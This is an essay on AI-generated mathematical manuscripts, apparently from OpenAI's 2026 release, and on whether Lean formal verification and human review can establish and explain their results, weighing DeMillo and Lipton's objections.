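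OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In November, DeMillo and Lipton wrote that the release reportedly contained "multiple mathematical defects", but they did not list them.

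Other results have held up. The Riemann hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2, and one 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's main library. Within days, somebody outside OpenAI had repeated the Lean check, and another paper had built on the result. But Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

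### Who checks the definitions?

DeMillo and Lipton object to such proofs on three grounds: specification, regress and utility. On specification, they argue that a model may mistranslate a conjecture into formal definitions and so prove the wrong theorem.

They illustrate the difficulty with Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. The formula works for a cube but not for every solid with flat faces:

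| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Euler took for granted that solids had no holes or cavities, and in 1750 nobody had the concepts to exclude them. Mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples and argument to reach a rigorous definition.

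A proof assistant would have helped here. If Euler's definition had admitted the picture frame, the formula would have been false and no proof could have passed. If it had excluded the frame, anyone could have seen the exclusion in the file. The example shows that finding a good definition takes insight, which a proof assistant's kernel does not supply. It is weaker evidence that formal proofs hide bad definitions, although other cases, such as quantifiers in the wrong order, show that they can. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture contradict this.

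Reading the definitions is much less work than reading the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the size of both for an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result had a Lean proof. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, often for notions that already have a standard meaning. To check the statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a reader has to read only 223 lines, but needs to know both Lean and von Neumann algebras, the conjecture's specialized subject. The project's own records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so another AI system had reviewed it.

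Kallel and El Louadi argue that a program can never fully take over this work, adapting a point James Fetzer made about computer programs in a 1988 paper. A program could compare a formal statement with the original question only if the question were also in formal language, and then somebody would have to check that second translation. So a person has to decide at some point what the question means. But people do not have to decide again for every theorem, because later statements can use definitions that experts have already examined in a shared library, as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis did.

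### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton make a regress argument that a formal proof only moves trust elsewhere. They write that to accept such a proof, a mathematician must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program's code is not enough to trust the program, because the tools used to inspect and compile it could also be at fault.

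*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that nobody needs to trust what a language model proposes, because the kernel will reject an incorrect proof. Developers can reduce the risk from the compiler and the kernel by running several independently written kernels and proving that some of them are correct.

DeMillo and Lipton's main evidence is the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which they blame on "shared architectural blind spots" in Lean's kernel and nanoda. But the bugs in the two programs were unrelated.

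DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma in a widely used library makes every theorem built on it worthless. Their reasoning is right, but such damage is easier to repair in a formal library than in ordinary mathematics. After fixing a kernel, developers can run it again on the whole library, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. Nobody can recheck the printed literature this way. In the classification of finite simple groups, an invalid argument from 1986 went unrepaired for forty years.

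*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) assesses the 1979 paper well, arguing that it was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. On this account, mathematicians by 2026 trusted the kernel's result and asked whether the formal statement was the right one. The response to the Collatz disproof was a social process too, since people read the proof, doubted it and repaired the checker.

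### What is an unread proof good for?

DeMillo and Lipton argue that even if the specification and the software were both perfect, an unreadable proof would convey only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They value proofs for techniques and ideas that other people can adapt. If a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from a manuscript, they consider its usefulness "effectively zero".

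The paper about zeros above 7/8 partly supports them. About six weeks after its release, its main theorem became a simple consequence of a much stronger one when the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The paper is now of interest for its method, which includes a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers such as primes), and somebody has to read it to learn the method.

The mathematician David Bessis makes a similar case from experience in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He writes that the theorem he ranks as his second best was easy to prove. The hard part was finding the right definitions, which later went into a 700-page book. His best theorem exists only as a remark on a conference slide. He believes that claiming it without writing a proof removed the incentive for anyone else to write one.

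DeMillo and Lipton report a related worry from the mathematician Terence Tao, that undigested machine solutions may discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and existing proofs have not always stopped mathematicians from looking for new ones. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first proofs, and mathematicians celebrated it.

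Even so, "effectively zero" is an exaggeration. Many theorems have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X". DeMillo and Lipton point out that such a theorem is valid either way, but anyone who wants to rely on X needs to know that the hypothesis is true. Software is a clearer case. If a library has been proved not to crash on a certain kind of file, its users benefit without understanding the proof.

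Proof checking also lets people work together on problems too large for any one of them. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that Tao surprised a panel of fellow prizewinners in 2014 by predicting projects with hundreds of participants, whose results computers might check. Organizers can divide a theorem into smaller statements for different people or AI systems to prove. The proof assistant checks each proof, so the organizers can combine them without trusting, or even knowing, whoever wrote them. Tao now calls this "big mathematics", in which people would do the creative parts and AI most of the technical work (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison 2026).

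OpenAI's release shows what can happen without such checks, since a sign error in one manuscript invalidated two others. The release's 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether equations have solutions in fractions, also relies on two of its other new results. Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. If all three had formal proofs, a reader could rely on the combination without checking each proof. But somebody would still have to decide how to divide the problem, which requires some understanding of the whole.

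### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman defends René Descartes's method of accepting nothing until entirely convinced of it. By this standard, Friedman does not know OpenAI's results are true without having studied them personally. The essay also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic's.

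Few scientists could meet this standard. A mathematician who cites the classification of finite simple groups relies on its many authors and referees, because hardly anyone has read the whole proof. A chemist who weighs a sample relies on whoever made and calibrated the balance. Such trust is reasonable if the source has a good record and other people can expose its mistakes. Lean has had bugs, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its checks with kernels written by different people. An appeal to authority is usually objectionable because it rests on who makes the claim, but the kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Friedman's description is therefore accurate only in a weak sense that also covers most of science.

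Lean compares less favourably with a colleague, who can explain why a theorem needs a certain assumption or whether the method might work on another problem. Lean's kernel, like a balance, cannot explain anything. Friedman borrows an example from Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. If you try to picture a third point, you soon see why there cannot be one. A Lean certificate would give you equally good reason to believe the claim, but it would not give you that insight. Friedman's complaint is therefore stronger when it is about understanding than when it is about justification.

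Scientists can therefore use a theorem as an established premise even if nobody understands its proof, provided that someone competent has checked what the theorem states. However, the theorem does not yet explain anything while nobody understands the proof.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Automatic checking prevents a model from getting a theorem accepted with an invented step. But a manuscript also describes earlier work, explains why the result matters and presents the argument in English. A language model can hallucinate in any of these parts, which the kernel does not check. People still have to choose the statements, judge their importance and explain the results.

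Kallel and El Louadi compare two OpenAI results from 2026 to show how much this work matters. In May, a model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a short version of the proof that they had verified themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier research. One of them, Will Sawin, later made the result more precise.

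The disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, from the August release, had a complete Lean proof but no such explanation. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the proof did not meet the requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, which looked machine-written, and other readers found an apparent error in it. Four weeks later, the dispute was still unresolved.

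Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes to human review, though two cases from different fields cannot establish this. They say the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. Since Lean accepted the proof, the groups must have that property unless there was an error in Lean's kernel. People argued for weeks about a point that the check had already settled, probably because so few of them could read the file. A more serious question is whether some of the other 21 local definitions match their usual meanings.

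As a test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that a developer choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the developer would risk embarrassment rather than rejection. The talk would quickly show whether anyone at the company could explain the theorem, though not whether the theorem is true.

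Nobody has measured how many results specialists can review. Kallel and El Louadi measured the length of the files, not the time experts need or have available. If comparing each formal statement with its original problem took two working days, one person would need 744 working days, or more than three years, to check all 372 problems. Alternatively, 372 specialists could check one each. A single release of this size is therefore manageable in principle, if enough qualified people are available and willing. A release of this size every month would occupy 35 to 40 specialists full time.

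Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but it was the most famous problem in mathematics, and less famous results may wait much longer. According to Signal Desk, the mathematicians who spoke to The Verge expected to need years to make sense of the October release. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, which should help, although training new specialists takes time even with funding.

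Clear labels would also help. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that mathematicians label speculative results to distinguish them from rigorous ones, as *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts. A repository could record separately whether a kernel has accepted a proof, whether a named specialist has compared the statement with the original problem, and whether anyone has published an explanation. Readers could then see which results are safe to use as premises and which still need an expert's attention.
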